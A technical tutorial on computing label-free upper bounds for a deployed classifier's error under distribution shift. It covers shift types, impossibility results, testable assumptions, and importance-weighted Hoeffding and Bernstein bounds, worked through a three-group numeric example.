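# Bounding a Deployed Classifier's Error on Shifted Data Without Labels

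## What a label-free error bound is and why it needs an assumption

A label-free error bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier goes wrong on new data, computed without the correct answers, or labels, for that data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Before putting one into use, its builders usually test it on a few thousand labeled cases kept out of training. If it gets 6% of those wrong, they expect it to get about 6% wrong in use. This expectation is sound as long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, meaning that the same kinds of input appear at the same rates and have the same labels. A distribution shift is a change in that distribution.

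The problem usually starts when a statistical test finds that recent inputs differ from a stored reference sample. Measuring the classifier's error again requires labels for the new cases. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) notes that in hospitals the diagnosis may arrive days, weeks or months after the image, and that paying experts to label images can cost too much. Someone still has to judge now whether the error is tolerable, using the classifier, the old labelled test cases and the new unlabelled inputs.

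### What a shift alarm leaves open

A shift test checks whether the inputs have changed, but the operator needs to know how high the classifier's error can now be. Input changes and higher error occur together less often than one might expect.

Kore and colleagues compared chest X-rays from different months, using 239,235 images taken from 2016 to 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A detector that combined a compressed description of each image with the classifier's own outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The classifier's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one), averaged over 14 conditions, hardly changed. That average may slightly understate the change in performance, because scores for single conditions moved more than averages did in the team's simulated shifts. The labels also came from software that reads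 radiologists' reports, which a new disease could make less accurate. When the team raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result, while samples of 4,000 did so at a 40% increase. Detection therefore depends partly on how many images the hospital samples, which is unrelated to the classifier's error.

Suppose each input has the same correct label before and after the shift, and let M be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. The old error is P_old(M), the share of old inputs in M, and the new error is P_new(M), the share of new inputs in M, so the error changes by P_new(M) − P_old(M). A shift that only moves probability among inputs outside M may trigger a shift test, but it leaves the error unchanged. If the new inputs fall in M less often than the old ones did, the error falls.

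On real data, a test for shift can raise an alarm even when the classifier has not lost a harmful amount of accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) sorted 14 shifts by how much accuracy the classifier lost, and counted a loss above about 4.8 percentage points as harmful. Seven of the shifts were harmless by that definition, but on five of them a standard test based on maximum mean discrepancy (a measure of the distance between two samples) raised an alarm practically every time. On one of those five, an income-prediction dataset, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

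In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the representations flagged all six of these changes, and a monitor on the outputs flagged none. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, they changed the outputs directly. The larger changes made the predicted probabilities worse, and the representation monitor missed all of them. These interventions were artificial, so they don't show how often either mistake happens in hospitals, but they do show that an alarm from a representation monitor, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of whether a classifier's predictions have become worse.

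### Bounds, estimates and the failure probability

The source is the distribution on which someone tested the classifier with labels. The target is the new distribution, which supplies inputs but no labels. The target error is the share of target cases that the classifier f gets wrong:

ε_T(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for a case (x, y) drawn from the target.

The source error ε_S(f) is the same quantity for the source distribution. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a shift counts as harmful when it raises the expected loss too far above its source level. Under 0-1 loss, this means that ε_T(f) exceeds ε_S(f) by too much.

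A label-free bound is a number U, computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, with the following property: if a stated assumption about the shift holds, then

Pr[ε_T(f) ≤ U] ≥ 1 − δ.

Redko, Morvant and colleagues trace this kind of "with probability at least 1 − δ" statement to the probably-approximately-correct framework of learning theory in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020). The small number δ is the failure probability, which is needed because a random sample can be unrepresentative. If an analyst drew fresh samples many times and recomputed U each time, U would be too low in at most a fraction δ of repetitions.

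Guarding against bad luck in the sample takes a fairly small margin. In the simplest case, with no shift and n labelled test cases, adding √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured error gives an upper limit on the true error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. With 5,000 cases and δ = 0.01, the margin is 2.1 percentage points. Cutting δ to 0.001 adds another half a point. The margin shrinks towards zero as n grows.

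The confidence level doesn't account for the possibility that the assumption is false. If the assumption excludes the actual shift, the bound can fail on every repetition, even with δ = 0.000001. People reading a monitoring report can easily miss that its "99% confidence" depends on the assumption, since the report may mention the assumption only in small print.

An estimate is a single predicted value of the target error, with no guarantee that the true error is below it. Estimates can be very accurate on average over many shifts, but an operator faces only one, as Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) stress in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They found that earlier estimation methods usually made classifiers look more accurate than they were, and that the gap widened as the true error rose. If the operator's limit is 12%, an estimate of 9% is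 therefore least trustworthy when the true error is far above that limit, which is when the operator most needs an accurate estimate.

Bounds have the opposite weakness. A bound of 100% is always true and tells nobody anything, and the same goes for a bound as high as the error of random guessing. The word for both is vacuous. Vacuous bounds are common: Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed four bounds on a digit-recognition task and an X-ray task, both chosen to be favourable, and in their basic form all four were vacuous on both. (Some became useful after a refinement that spends part of the training data on tightening the bound.)

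### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Redko and colleagues describe a user who trains a spam filter on a work mailbox and then copies its settings to a personal one. Private messages are far more common in the personal mailbox, but a given message is equally likely to be spam in either.

Subpopulation shift means that the proportions of known groups change while the kinds of cases within each group stay the same. In the simulation study *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a classifier for diabetic eye disease caught between 50% and 79% of the patients who needed referral, depending on their ethnic group. If the ethnic mix of a clinic's patients changed, the classifier's overall detection rate would change even though its rate within each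 group stayed the same.

Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The thesis *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) gives a standard example, in which a disease is more common in one population than in another, but sick people's body temperature and heart rate have the same distribution in both.

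In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Suppose the mailbox owner gets tired of newsletters and starts to count them as spam. The same messages arrive as before, so a test on the inputs detects no change, but the filter is now wrong about every newsletter it lets through.

Another condition that matters is overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. A hospital can lose overlap when it buys a new scanner. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner, or an update to the image-processing software, changes the look of the images and can degrade performance. If the old scanner never produced images like the new ones, the old labels contain no direct evidence about the new ones.

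### Two worlds with the same data

Without an assumption, no method can give a useful bound, however much unlabelled data it uses.

Suppose a classifier labels each input "sick" or "healthy", and 40% of target inputs fall in a region A where the target differs from the source (images from a new scanner, say). We can compare two possible worlds.

1. In the first world the labels in A are the expected ones. The classifier gets 5% wrong in A and 5% wrong elsewhere, so its target error is 5%.
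2. In the second world the target inputs are exactly the same, and so are the labels outside A. Inside A every label is reversed. The classifier sees the same images and makes the same predictions, so the 95% that it got right in A are now wrong. Its target error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 41%.
3. The analyst's data are the same in both worlds. The labelled cases come from the source, which the two worlds share. The target inputs have the same distribution, because the worlds differ only in labels that nobody has seen. Predictions and confidence scores depend on the inputs alone, so they match too.
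4. Any procedure for computing a bound therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it involves chance, such as a randomly initialised second model, its results have the same distribution in both.
5. To be valid in the second world with δ = 0.01, the procedure must return at least 41% at least 99 times in 100. It then does so in the first world as well, where the truth is 5%. A procedure that usually returns something lower is invalid in the second world.

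In general, if A holds a share q of the target and the classifier errs on a fraction a of A in the first world, reversing the labels on A adds q(1 − 2a) to the error. If nothing ties target labels to source labels, labels outside A can change too, and in one possible world every target label differs from the classifier's prediction. The only bound that holds in that world is 100%.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't break the tie. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of the result for methods that return a set of labels in place of one. Unlimited target inputs pin down the input distribution ever more precisely and leave the hidden labels as open as before, so a method that is safe in both worlds has to return needlessly large sets in one of them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues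 (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state the condition exactly for accuracy. One can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions together single out one possible relation between target inputs and labels. (Formal impossibility theorems for the related problem of training a classifier for the target go back at least to Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*.)

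The second world is implausible because scanners don't turn sick patients into healthy ones, but ruling it out takes knowledge of scanners and patients that isn't in the data. In other pairs of worlds, both are plausible. Garg and colleagues give a pair in which the same data imply one error under covariate shift and a different error under label shift, and a made-up clinic illustrates the effect in round numbers.

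Suppose 100 of a clinic's last 1,000 patients were sick, and 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones had a fever. A classifier that labels every patient with a fever sick gets 90 healthy patients and 20 sick ones wrong, an error of 11%. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 45%. Perhaps an outbreak has made more patients sick, while fever is as common as before among the sick and among the healthy (label shift). Half the patients must then be sick to produce that much fever, and the error is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. Or perhaps a similar practice nearby has started sending over its feverish patients, and the chance of being sick is unchanged both for patients with a fever and for those without (covariate shift). Then 90 in 170 feverish patients are healthy, 20 in 830 of the others are sick, and the error is 0.45 × 52.9% + 0.55 × 2.4%, or about 25%. If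 the clinic's limit is 20%, it should keep the classifier in the first case and withdraw it in the second, but its unlabelled records look the same in both.

An assumption helps by ruling out some of the possible worlds. Han and colleagues state that their result does not exclude guarantees under covariate shift, label shift, or a cap on how much more common any input-label pair can become. In the scanner example, covariate shift together with overlap would rule out the reversed world, because the source would then contain labelled images from A and those labels would carry over. Covariate shift alone would not be enough, because if the source has no images from A, there are no old labels there to contradict and both worlds satisfy the assumption.

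Sometimes the assumption is implicit in the formula. The classical bounds include a term called the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that a single model in a given class can reach. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that nobody can in general estimate this term without target labels, so dropping it because it is "probably small" is an assumption about the labels. Error estimates also rest on assumptions. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that relying on a method because it did well on past benchmarks amounts to assuming that whatever made it work there will hold for the next shift too. The data can't always be used to check the assumption afterwards. For example, Breitholtz and Johansson say that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

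### A running example

Each later section computes its bound on the same hypothetical example. An operator has 5,000 held-out labelled cases from the source, on which the classifier makes 300 mistakes, an error of 6%. The cases fall into three known groups, such as hospital wards or types of customer. After a shift alarm, the operator collects 5,000 new unlabelled cases and finds that the mix of groups has changed a great deal.

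| Group | Source cases | Source share | Source errors | Source error rate | Target cases | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 60% | 120 | 4% | 1,000 | 20% |
| B | 1,500 | 30% | 90 | 6% | 1,500 | 30% |
| C | 500 | 10% | 90 | 18% | 2,500 | 50% |
| All | 5,000 | 100% | 300 | 6% | 5,000 | unknown error |

The operator can tolerate a target error of at most 12% and sets δ = 0.01. How to act on a bound above or below that limit is a separate decision.

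If the data had not shifted, Hoeffding's margin of 2.1 points would put the upper limit on the error at 8.1%, well under 12%. But the group with the highest error rate has grown from a tenth of the cases to half. The operator knows about the classifier's mistakes in that group only from 500 old cases, and the unlabelled data can only partly show whether the 2,500 new cases resemble them.

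## Choosing an assumption about the shift that can be defended

The operator should choose an assumption before choosing a method. It is safer to write down what changed at the site, and why, before computing anything, because an operator who tries several assumptions may be tempted to keep the one whose bound falls below 12%. Adding an assumption often makes a bound tighter, as Kouw and Loog (2018) point out in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*.

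Most of the evidence for an assumption about the shift comes from outside the data. If an equipment log lists a new scanner, the patients are probably the same but their images look different. A new referral contract probably means different patients with the same kind of images, which calls for a different assumption.

### What each assumption forbids

Covariate shift assumes that the probability of a label given the input stays the same. This is plausible when cases are selected using only the classifier's inputs and people assign labels as they did before. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, considers it reasonable for tagging words with their parts of speech but warns that it may fail elsewhere. It can fail, for example, when the input omits something that affects the label. Kouw and Loog describe a system trained on older patients that may treat a blood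 pressure as normal even when it signals a risk in younger ones. If the classifier's input includes blood pressure but not age, the relation between input and label changes when the age mix does. Adding age to the input fixes this, but if the source data has no young patients, there is no longer overlap. Richer inputs generally make covariate shift more plausible but overlap harder to achieve.

Subpopulation shift assumes that the proportions of the known groups may change but the distribution within each group does not. Records of where the cases come from can support this assumption. In the running example, group C grew from 10% to 50% of cases. If a company started to send more of its ordinary C customers through the classifier, the group's old 18% error rate may well carry over. If the company bought a competitor and took on that firm's C customers, group C may now contain different kinds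 of people, and the old rate may not hold.

Under label shift, each class looks the same in the new data as in the training data. This assumption suits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, but it fails if the new patients are at an earlier stage of the disease. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) also mentions fraud detection, which seems a weaker example because fraudsters' methods change as well as their numbers.

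Label shift is a strong assumption that gives a bound with little extra work. Under it, the classifier's recall for each class (the share of that class it gets right) stays fixed, so its accuracy can't fall below its lowest recall, as Zhang and colleagues observe. In the fever example from the previous section, the recalls were 80% for sick patients and 90% for healthy ones, so the error is at most 20% whatever the new mix of patients. But if the true change was the covariate shift in that example, the error was about 25%, which is above the supposedly guaranteed limit.

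Smoothness of the error means that the classifier's chance of a mistake changes by at most a fixed amount, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between inputs. If the classifier errs on 5% of cases at one point and the constant is 2, it errs on at most 25% of cases at any point 0.1 away. A gradual physical change, such as a sensor slowly losing sensitivity, can support this assumption if it moves each reading only a small distance under the chosen measure. Ben-David notes that a strict version of the condition, applied to labels, holds only if the data fall into well-separated clusters with one label each, and calls this unrealistically optimistic for natural tasks. A weaker version allows exceptions for a small share of inputs, so that the boundaries between classes run through regions with little data.

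Disagreement-discrepancy bounds assume that some simple critic's disagreement with the classifier rises from source to target by at least as much as the classifier's error does. The support for this assumption is indirect, such as a reason to think that the classifier's internal features still separate the classes.

### Checks that can refute an assumption

Unlabelled data can contradict some of these assumptions, but passing such a check never proves an assumption, because other kinds of shift may pass it too.

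To probe overlap, the operator can train a domain classifier, a second model that guesses whether an input is old or new. The operator pools the 5,000 old and 5,000 new inputs, trains the model on half of them and applies it to the rest. If the model gives an input a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) estimates its importance weight, which is how many times more common it is in the target than in the source. With the group as the only feature, a case in C has a probability of 2,500/3,000, or 83%, and a weight of 5. An input with a probability of 99.9% has a weight of about 1,000, which means that the source has practically nothing like it. (Estimating such weights accurately is a separate problem.)

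Checking for overlap with a domain classifier can mislead in both directions. If a new scanner prints the date in a corner of each image, the domain classifier separates the samples perfectly, although the date has nothing to do with the disease. Cropping the corner restores overlap, and the covariate shift assumption then has to hold for the cropped images. If the domain classifier can't separate the samples, it may be too weak to detect the difference.

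Under subpopulation shift, old and new inputs should look alike within each group, and the operator can test this for each group. Suppose the classifier flagged 30% of the 500 old cases in C and flags 45% of the 2,500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cases in C have changed, so the operator can no longer justify relying on the old error rate for C.

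Label shift makes a sharper prediction. If only the class proportions have changed, the distribution of the classifier's scores on the target must be a mixture of its source distributions for the separate classes:

p_T(s) = Σ_y π_y · p_S(s | y),

where s is the score, π_y is the unknown share of class y in the target, and the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. To test this, the operator takes these steps:

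1. Make a histogram of scores for each class from the labelled source cases.
2. Make one histogram of scores for all the target cases.
3. Find the class shares whose mixture comes closest to the target histogram.
4. Simulate many samples from the fitted mixture, drawing the source histograms afresh as well, and check whether the real misfit is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

For example, suppose that 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients in the source data got a medium score. Under label shift, 10% of target patients would then get a medium score, whatever the share of sick patients. If 30% do, the operator should reject the label shift assumption.

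The test needs more score bins than there are classes. With only two bins, fever and no fever, the clinic's new fever rate of 45% fits a mixture with half the patients sick, and only a rate below 10% or above 80% would have refuted label shift. The standard estimate of the new class shares, which Zhang and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. It multiplies the classifier's average outputs on the target data by the inverse of its confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes). There are as many equations as unknowns, so a solution nearly always exists, and only an impossible one, such as a negative share, is evidence against label shift.

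Covariate shift itself cannot be checked this way, because it concerns only the missing labels. Even a few hundred new labels may not help much. Ben-David and colleagues explain that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled cases, the same input hardly ever appears in both samples, so any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. To find a contradiction, the operator has to treat similar inputs as the same, which is a smoothness assumption.

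Unlabelled data can't test the smoothness assumption either, but labelled source cases can show that a particular Lipschitz constant is too small. If the classifier's error rate is 5% in one well-sampled cluster and 45% in another at a distance of 0.1, the constant must be at least about 4. This doesn't show how suddenly the error rate changes among the new inputs. The critic assumption compares a critic with the true target labels, so it can't be refuted without those labels.

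### Inputs that never occurred in the source

When overlap fails, the covariate shift assumption is not well defined. It requires the source and target to have the same label probabilities at each input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the source's label probabilities are arbitrary for inputs that cannot occur in the source, because any values assigned there describe the source distribution equally well.

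In the hospital example, 40% of new images come from a scanner absent from the source. Suppose that each image has one correct label and that the source and target label rules agree on all the other images. We can measure concept shift as the share of target images on which the rules disagree. If we extend the source's rule to the new scanner's images so that it matches the target's, the concept shift is zero. If we extend it the opposite way, the concept shift is 40%. Both choices fit the same source and target distributions, so the question of whether the label rule changed on those images has no answer.

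For a bound on target error, images that appear only in the source, such as those from a retired scanner, are useless but harmless. Images that appear only in the target are a problem because they count towards the error, and reweighting can't help with them when there are no similar source images to weight. Chen and Xia repair the definition by using a transport plan between the two distributions to pair each target input with nearby source inputs, then comparing the labels within pairs. The result is well defined, but computing it takes labels from both source and target, and the error bound they build on it needs a Lipschitz condition on the model and the loss.

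### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Ben David and colleagues studied three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance between the two input distributions, and a small joint error, meaning that some model in the class being considered has a low combined error on both distributions. They measured the distance by how differently the two distributions weight the regions where two models in the class can disagree. They proved that covariate shift plus only one of the other two assumptions can't guarantee successful learning, however large the samples are.

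Their simplest construction places inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The source uses only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target uses only the even-numbered ones. No point occurs in both, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The points interleave, so fine enough spacing makes the distance between source and target as small as one likes. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the available data would be identical because they don't include those labels. Any classifier's target errors in these two cases add up to 100%, so a bound that is valid in both must be at least 50%.

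The construction for covariate shift with a small joint error puts the target into a narrow slice of the source's range and interleaves the source and target points there. Whichever of the two labelings the target has, some model is correct on the slice and makes few errors on the rest of the source, so the joint error is small in both cases. The learner still has no way to determine which labeling is the true one.

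Ben David and colleagues note that a trace of overlap doesn't solve the problem, since a sample of any realistic size will probably miss points that have a very small probability. They also built two tasks with identical source data and identical target inputs. Training on reweighted source data cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other, where the target labels are reversed and the covariate shift assumption fails.

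These theorems leave two options. One is to assume that the distance and the joint error are both small, which is sufficient without covariate shift. The other is to assume covariate shift with substantial overlap. In a simple form of this given by Ben-David, if every input is at least some fixed fraction as common in the source as in the target, the target error is at most the source error divided by that fraction. In the running example, if the cases inside each group are unchanged, the smallest ratio of source to target frequency is 10%/50% = 0.2, for group C. The target error is then at most 6%/0.2 = 30%, before any margin for sampling. This bound isn't vacuous, but it is far above the operator's limit of 12%.

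Overlap can still leave too little data, as Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved. They allowed very favourable conditions. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and one of two models, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect on the target. Measured with those two models, the distance between the distributions is zero. All that remains is to find out which model is the right one. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, no algorithm can reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ on every such problem if

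old cases + new cases < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Take ε = 12% and δ = 0.01. An input made of 28 yes/no features has about 268 million possible values, so the minimum is about 14,100 cases, and the operator has 10,000.

A made-up case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose half of the 268 million inputs, chosen at random, have the label 0 and the rest have the label 1. The source is drawn evenly from all of them, and the target is drawn evenly from one half. The operator can tell which half only if a target input also appears in the labeled source sample. With 5,000 cases from each, there are 25 million source-target pairs, each with a 1 in 268 million chance of matching, so the operator would see a match in only about one attempt in eleven.

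The theorem is about learning, but it also limits error bounds. If a procedure always gave valid bounds, and low ones whenever the error was low, a learner could apply it to both models and keep the one with the lower bound. Smooth labels don't remove the limit. With d measurements scaled from 0 to 1 and a Lipschitz constant L, the total number of cases required is at least √((L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ))), or about 16,900 for L = 2 and d = 18.

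However, Ben-David and Urner found settings where sample sizes close to this limit are enough, and most of the sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are easy to collect. The limit depends on how finely the assumption describes the inputs. If the operator can defend an assumption about three recorded groups, |X| is 3 and the limit is trivial. This is a good reason to prefer assumptions about a few recorded categories over assumptions about every possible image.

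One objection is that these theorems describe contrived worst cases. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider classical worst-case analyses too pessimistic because they give hard but rare problems too much influence. They instead measure average difficulty under an assumed, known probability distribution over combinations of source, target and label rule. Even then, a learner with unlimited data can determine the label rule only on inputs that occur in the source. On other inputs it relies on the assumed distribution, which someone must still justify for the particular site.

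### From knowledge to method

The table lists what an operator might know about a shift and the methods that this knowledge permits.

| What the operator knows | Assumption | What unlabelled data can refute | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded groups changed in size and still contain the same kinds of case | Subpopulation shift | Unchanged inputs within each group | Group error rates |
| Selection depended only on recorded inputs, and labelling is unchanged | Covariate shift with overlap | Overlap only | Reweighting, weighted prediction sets |
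| Classes became more or less common, and each looks as it did before | Label shift | The mixture of class-wise scores | Reweighting by class, prediction sets |
| Inputs drifted a short way in a meaningful distance | Smooth error | Nothing | Optimal-transport bound |
| One model of the class could do well on both old and new data | Small joint error | Nothing | Domain-divergence bound |
| The features probably still separate the classes | Some simple critic is worse than the truth | Nothing | Disagreement-discrepancy bound |
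| The meaning of the labels changed, or nobody knows the cause | None | Not applicable | No label-free bound; label some new cases |

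## Reweighting labelled data to match the new inputs

When covariate shift and overlap both hold, the old labelled cases contain every kind of input the classifier now receives, but in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects the proportions by multiplying each old case's error by its importance weight and averaging the results.

### Why the weighted average equals the target error

Write η(x) for the probability that the classifier gets input x wrong. The target error is the average of η over the target inputs:

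ε_T(f) = Σ_x P_T(x) · η(x).

Overlap guarantees that P_S(x) is above zero wherever P_T(x) is, so we can multiply and divide each term by P_S(x):

ε_T(f) = Σ_x P_S(x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · η(x).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x), and the sum is now an average over source inputs. Covariate shift lets us take η from the source too, because neither the classifier's prediction for x nor the probability of each label has changed. Therefore

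ε_T(f) = E_S[w(x) · L],

where L is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. (With continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.) Other performance measures need a similar correction. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that true-positive rates and AUROC also average over the input mix, so they can change even if the relation between input and label is stable.

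The operator's estimate is the average of w · L over the n labelled source cases. If the weights are exact, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples, as Cortes, Mansour and Mohri note in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010).

### Computing the weights

Nobody hands the operator the weights, so they have to come from a domain classifier like the one in the overlap check. The full procedure has five steps:

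1. Set aside some of the labelled source cases for the domain classifier, which needs only their inputs.
2. Train it to tell those inputs from a sample of target inputs, and check its probabilities on inputs it has not seen.
3. For each remaining labelled case, turn the probability p of being new into a weight, w = (p / (1 − p)) · (n_S / n_T), where n_S and n_T are the numbers of old and new inputs in the training data of step 2.
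4. Multiply each mistake by its weight and average over the remaining cases, counting correct answers as zero.
5. Add a margin for sampling luck.

The factor n_S / n_T corrects for the sample sizes, which affect the odds p / (1 − p) along with the distributions. If the operator trains on twice as many new inputs as old ones, the odds are twice as high as they should be. According to *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), any probabilistic classifier can supply the weights up to such a constant factor.

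Step 1 matters because a flexible domain classifier can memorise its training inputs and give the old ones a probability near zero of being new. If the operator measured the error on those same cases, their weights would be too small, and so would the estimate. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), which builds prediction sets with such weights, keeps the two samples separate. In one experiment, it uses 500 cases for calibration and 500 different ones to train the domain classifier, a set of shallow decision trees. It also measures, on a held-out sample of old and new inputs, how well the domain classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies.

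That last check matters more than the domain classifier's accuracy, because the weight depends on the predicted probability p and is very sensitive to small changes in p near 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.505 raises the odds by 2%, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles them, from 99 to 199.

### The running example

If the weights depend only on the group, dividing the target shares by the source shares gives weights of 1/3, 1 and 5. With three groups there is practically nothing to memorise, so the operator can use all 5,000 labelled cases.

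| Group | Source cases | Weight w | Mistakes | w × mistakes | w² × cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 1/3 | 120 | 40 | 333 |
| B | 1,500 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 1,500 |
| C | 500 | 5 | 90 | 450 | 12,500 |
| All | 5,000 | | 300 | 580 | 14,333 |

The estimated target error is 580 / 5,000 = 11.6%, nearly double the source error of 6% and just under the operator's limit of 12%. Group C makes up a tenth of the labelled cases but contributes more than three quarters of the estimate. One mistake in C counts as much as fifteen in A, so a few more or fewer mistakes among those 500 cases can change the estimate a lot.

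The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals n when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single case holds nearly all the weight. Here it is 5,000² / 14,333, or about 1,740. The operator has 5,000 labelled cases, but the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 1,740 labelled target cases.

### Margins for the weighted average

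The simplest margin uses only the largest weight M. The product w · L lies between 0 and M, so Hoeffding's inequality applies once we stretch it by a factor of M:

ε_T(f) ≤ estimate + M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With M = 5 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 5 × 2.15 = 10.7 percentage points, and the bound is 22.3%. Breitholtz and Johansson also divide the weighted loss by its largest possible value, to extend a bound for neural networks to shifted data. They assume the weights are computed perfectly, and their largest weight is about 11.

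This margin is wasteful, because it allows for the possibility that w · L is often 5, when in fact it is 0 in 94% of cases. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance σ² of w · L instead:

ε_T(f) ≤ estimate + b + √(b² + 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n), with b = M ln(1/δ) / 3n.

In the example, the average of w² · L is (13.3 + 90 + 2,250) / 5,000 = 0.471. Subtracting 0.116² gives σ² = 0.457. The margin is then 3.1 points, and the bound is 14.7%. M now appears only in b, which shrinks much faster than the main term as n grows.

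The σ² in this formula is the true variance, but the operator has only the sample variance. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality accounts for the difference and gives a bound of 15.9%. Most real inputs also need a trained domain classifier. If training it took half the labelled cases, the plain Bernstein bound on the other 2,500 would rise from 14.7% to 16.0%.

Cortes and colleagues also derive a version that needs only the weights. They bound the variance by the average of w² over the source, which equals the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This average is 14,333 / 5,000 = 2.87, or n / n_eff, so the effective sample size and the divergence can each be computed from the other. The resulting bound is 19.2%, which is looser than 14.7% because it treats every case as a possible mistake.

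None of these figures is below 12%. With the same error rates and weights, the operator would need about 270,000 labelled source cases to bring the Bernstein bound down to the limit. More unlabelled target cases would hardly help, because with 5,000 of them, sampling error in the groups' target shares contributes a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate.

### When the weights have no upper limit

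The largest weight can be infinite even when the old and new inputs have almost identical distributions. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a commentary on the work of Cortes and colleagues, gives the example of two normal distributions with the same spread and means of 0 and 0.05. The ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tail, so any bound that uses the largest weight is infinite.

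The average of w² can still be finite, because the huge weights belong to inputs that are rare under both distributions. Cortes and colleagues prove that a finite average is enough for a bound. Their bound for a whole class of models at once shrinks more slowly with the sample size n, like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). For some classes of models, they also give a lower limit on the deviation that grows with the average of w², so the dependence on w² there is not just a result of how they proved the bound.

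Reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the average squared weight is finite. Enabe and Provasi (2026) show in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* that for two normal distributions whose means lie μ standard deviations apart, the effective share of the sample is e^(−μ²). That share is 78% at μ = 0.5 but 1.8% at μ = 2, where 5,000 cases count as only about 92. Small shifts in many features also add up. If 20 independent features each move by half a standard deviation, the effective size of the same 5,000-case sample is about 34.

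The spread matters as well as the mean. In another example from Cortes and colleagues, both distributions have the same centre but the target is ten times wider. The source covers the middle of the target, but a source sample contains only a few points far from the centre, and their very large weights dominate all the others.

### What the margin leaves out

All of these margins assume exact weights. With estimated weights ŵ, the average settles on the wrong number however many labelled cases there are, and the bias is

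ε_T(f) − E_S[ŵ · L] = E_S[(w − ŵ) · L].

Enabe and Provasi give two upper bounds on the size of the bias that errors in the weights cause in the estimate. The first is the average absolute error of the weights. The second is the root-mean-square error of the weights times the root-mean-square of the loss. When the loss counts mistakes, its root-mean-square is the square root of the source error.

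If the domain classifier gives group C a weight of 4 instead of 5, the estimate falls from 11.6% to 9.8% and the Bernstein bound from 14.7% to 12.3%. The actual bias is 1.8 percentage points, while the two limits on it are 10 and 7.7 points. Both limits hold but are very loose, and the operator can't compute either without knowing the true weights.

Averaging the weights over the source is a check that needs no extra data. True weights average exactly 1, and these average 0.9, so something is wrong. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 490 / 4,500 = 10.9% here. This recovers part of the loss, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

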